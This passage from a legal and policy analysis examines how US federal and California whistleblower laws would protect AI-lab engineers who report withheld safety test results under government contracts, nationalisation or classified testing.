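The Senate has voted twice to remove the intelligence exclusion. It first did so on 29 April 2026, when it passed S. 874, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. Its sponsor, Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, said that contractors' staff had weaker protection than either federal or private-sector employees (Congressional Record, 2026). S. 874 would also end the exception for mandatory orders and protect employees who refuse to break a law or rule related to a federal contract. In version A, a binding rule required the report to include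 the failed result. Under the bill, the engineer could refuse to sign the incomplete report if that rule was related to the contract.

A drafting error in S. 874 would have deleted the rule that most helps employees, which sets the burden of proof. The bill would have replaced paragraph (7) of the enforcement rules for defence contractors with a new ban on waiving employees' rights, but Congress had renumbered those paragraphs in December 2024, and paragraph (7) is now the burden-of-proof rule. On 21 May the Senate passed a nearly identical bill, S. 4631, which replaces paragraph (8) instead (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026).

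The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. It has most of the same improvements but keeps both intelligence exclusions. The two chambers still have to settle their differences, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, so the article's headline is premature. The House bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 21 July, according to U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). Like Grassley's AI bill, these bills will lapse unless both chambers agree on a text before this Congress ends.

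Even the Senate's version would leave cleared staff exposed. It keeps a clause providing that section 4712 creates no new right to disclose classified information. It would probably also do little for an engineer who loses a clearance. The engineer could sue the contractor, but the contractor would reply that it could not keep an uncleared person in a cleared job. Under the Supreme Court's *Egan* decision, the court would probably refuse to examine why the agency revoked the clearance. That is an inference, since no court has had to apply these provisions.

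### A government-owned laboratory run by a contractor

The Energy Department owns the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, but private companies run them and employ most of the staff. If the government bought an AI lab's computers and models and kept the company as operator, an engineer might keep the same manager and employer. Section 4712 would normally apply, because the Energy Department is a civilian department. It would not apply to work for the NSA or for the department's own intelligence office, which is part of the intelligence community.

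Part 708 of the department's own regulations also protects contractors' employees who tell the contractor, a department official or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger. If the contractor retaliates, employees have 90 days to complain to the department, which can hold a hearing and order reinstatement. They normally have to choose between this procedure and a claim under another law.

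The department has rarely punished contractors for retaliating against whistleblowers. Wise (2016), in *Whistleblower protections expanded to include government contractors*, describes a Government Accountability Office audit that followed repeated complaints of retaliation at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. The auditors reviewed 87 complaint files from ten of the department's largest nuclear facilities and found that the department had issued only two violation notices in 20 years. That figure counts penalties against companies, so some employees may still have won their own cases. A department that needs a company to run a laboratory has an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with it, and the same would be true of an AI project that only a few companies could run.

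In December 2016 Congress made section 4712 permanent and, as Wise reports, stopped contractors from charging taxpayers for the legal costs of defending against retaliation claims. The ban matters most at government-owned laboratories, where the government usually reimburses the operator's costs and could otherwise end up paying to fight the whistleblower.

### A federal agency

If the engineer became a Commerce or Energy employee, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 would replace the contractor statutes. The engineer would lose the right to a jury trial but gain a limited freedom to take unclassified information to the press. Claims that the employer misled investors would mostly disappear, because federal agencies have no investors.

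At the NSA, the engineer would have only the intelligence rules, with no court to enforce them, but could use the urgent-concern procedure.

The choice of agency could therefore matter more to the engineer than nationalisation itself. A new agency might not stay under the 1989 Act either. If the AI project analysed intercepted messages and guarded its models against foreign spies, the Act might allow the president to exclude it as an intelligence unit. Congress could prevent this uncertainty by naming the applicable whistleblower law in the statute that creates the project.

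### When a test becomes classified

Classification can change the engineer's position even if the employer stays the same. President Trump's order of June 2026 asked labs to submit advanced models voluntarily for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also directed three departments to develop a classified process for testing frontier models, with the NSA's director acting for the Defense Department, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

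Suppose the lab runs its own biological weapons test on Monday and the model fails. On Wednesday the engineer, who has a clearance, helps the NSA run a classified test on the same model, and it fails again. The report to the lab's executives omits both results.

| Recipient | Monday's result | Wednesday's result |
|---|---|---|
| Lab executive without a clearance | Lawful | Possible crime |
| California's Attorney General | Protected if the engineer is a covered employee under SB 53 | Possible crime unless the recipient has authority to see it |
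| Cleared inspector general for the NSA | Probably protected under SB 53 | Lawful, but protection against retaliation is uncertain |
| Journalist | Possible breach of the NDA | Possible crime |

The first row is the most worrying for safety because the law may bar the engineer from discussing Wednesday's test with the executive who could cancel the release.

Officials cannot normally classify Monday's result just because it is alarming. Under the executive order on classification, the government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. If the lab had run Monday's test for the NSA, that result could be classified too. The engineer should keep the two sets of records apart and report only Monday's result to people without clearance. Even adding that the government had found the same thing could disclose classified information.

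A voluntary review may also leave the engineer with a duty of secrecy but little protection. The contractor statutes and the 2018 extension cover contractors' staff, and a lab that submits a model voluntarily might not be a contractor. A court could treat the testing agreement as a contract, but this will remain uncertain until a case arises. SB 53 could help a covered employee who reported to a cleared federal official, since the law protects reports to a "federal authority". This too is an inference from the text.

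### Could California still enforce its law?

California almost certainly could not enforce SB 53 against a federal agency. The Constitution bars states from regulating federal operations unless Congress clearly allows it. Federal employees also generally have to use the remedies Congress has given them.

A contractor's position is less certain. States may usually apply their laws to federal contractors if those laws do not single out the contractors or obstruct federal work. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford to claim workers' compensation, because the law treated the federal government's contractors worse than other employers. SB 53 should pass that test because it applies to frontier developers whether or not they work for the government. Section 1102.5, California's general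 whistleblower statute, is even more likely to pass because it covers employers of all kinds.

Several obstacles would remain for an engineer suing a contractor in California:

- SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.
- Newer state laws generally do not apply on land where the federal government has exclusive jurisdiction, such as some military bases.
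- The government could claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of court and can end a lawsuit.

The conflict clause could matter even before anyone retaliates. Suppose the lab's safety framework forbids deploying a model that fails the weapons test, but a federal contract requires the lab to deliver it anyway. The contract might override the state duty to follow the framework, leaving the engineer with no violation to report. Such a contract is plausible, since Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. No court has considered how SB 53 would apply here, so this is legal inference.

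### Do public employees have stronger protection?

Bommasani and colleagues concluded in their California report that public employees generally have stronger whistleblower protection than private ones. For example, suppose a Commerce Department engineer and a product engineer at a Californian lab each warn of a danger that breaks no law. If the contractor statutes do not cover the lab, only the Commerce engineer could clearly rely on a law that protects the warning.

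A safety evaluator at a lab has stronger protection than an NSA tester working there. Under SB 53 the evaluator can sue and ask a judge for a temporary order against retaliation, while the tester has to persuade the NSA to correct itself. Peters's claim that contractors' staff have the weakest protection is too sweeping, since section 4712 lets them take a case to a jury, an option the 1989 Act does not give federal employees.

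The report's statement may well be true of most public employees, because most of them work outside intelligence. But it is a poor guide to a government AI project, which would probably be secret and might well involve the intelligence agencies.

### Would a government project receive more warnings?

Supporters of a government project can point out that it would give staff official channels that private labs lack. An inspector general could demand the original test data. If the project belonged to an intelligence agency, the law would also require the agency to keep the intelligence committees informed of its significant activities. Committees can already subpoena private labs, but they have to know what to ask for.

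Government employees would also have no company shares to lose, so federal managers could not put them under the kind of financial pressure that Daniel Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI. But a manager who suspects an employee of whistleblowing may be able to start an inquiry into that employee's clearance. A researcher dismissed by OpenAI can apply to Anthropic, but one who loses a clearance may be unable to work anywhere in a nationalised industry.

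The best argument for a government project is that the person who receives a warning could have the authority to stop the model. California's Attorney General has no clear power to block a dangerous but lawful release, while the head of a federal project could cancel it that day. But the government may not need to own the labs to act on a warning. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The administration imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and another model worldwide, according to Lau and colleagues. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month. Jassy's warning had an effect because he could reach a cabinet secretary, and few engineers can.

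Secrecy is the main argument on the other side. At a private lab, an engineer who fails to persuade managers can resign, criticise the company in public and get lawmakers' attention within days, as Jacob Coxon did. In a classified project, he might have had to submit his post for government review first, and he could have gone to prison for revealing a classified test result to support it. Outside experts would not have been able to check his claims either.

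In a government project, the officials accused of wrongdoing may also control the channel for reporting it. The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard had to wait for security directions from her own office. A private lab's managers can suppress an internal complaint just as easily, but they cannot forbid an employee from taking it to the authorities.

Another order from Trump, dated 20 November 2026, requires federal contractors to immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold privileged communications (White House, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting*, 2026). A contractor that refuses could lose its contracts. The order covers informal requests as well as subpoenas, according to the National Law Review's *New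 Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House*.

The administration's reason for ordering contractors to alert the White House of congressional requests is that officials will not share sensitive information with contractors if it may leak. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She also warned that whistleblower law does not protect a company from losing its contracts for answering Congress.

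Individual employees are in a better position, because an executive order cannot override the contractor statutes. The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) advises that employers generally cannot require staff to notify the company before making a protected disclosure. But it finds two questions unsettled: whether a "congressional request" includes a committee aide's call to a single engineer, and whether an instruction under the order could count as the kind of mandatory directive that excuses a contractor's retaliation. No court has decided the second question. The Senate and House bills would remove that excuse, but only the Senate's would do so for intelligence contractors.

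A government AI project could use review panels like those Hastings-Woodhouse describes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of cleared experts could examine the missing test result without disclosing it. The panel would be most useful if its members did not report to the head of the AI project and could delay deployment until they had finished.
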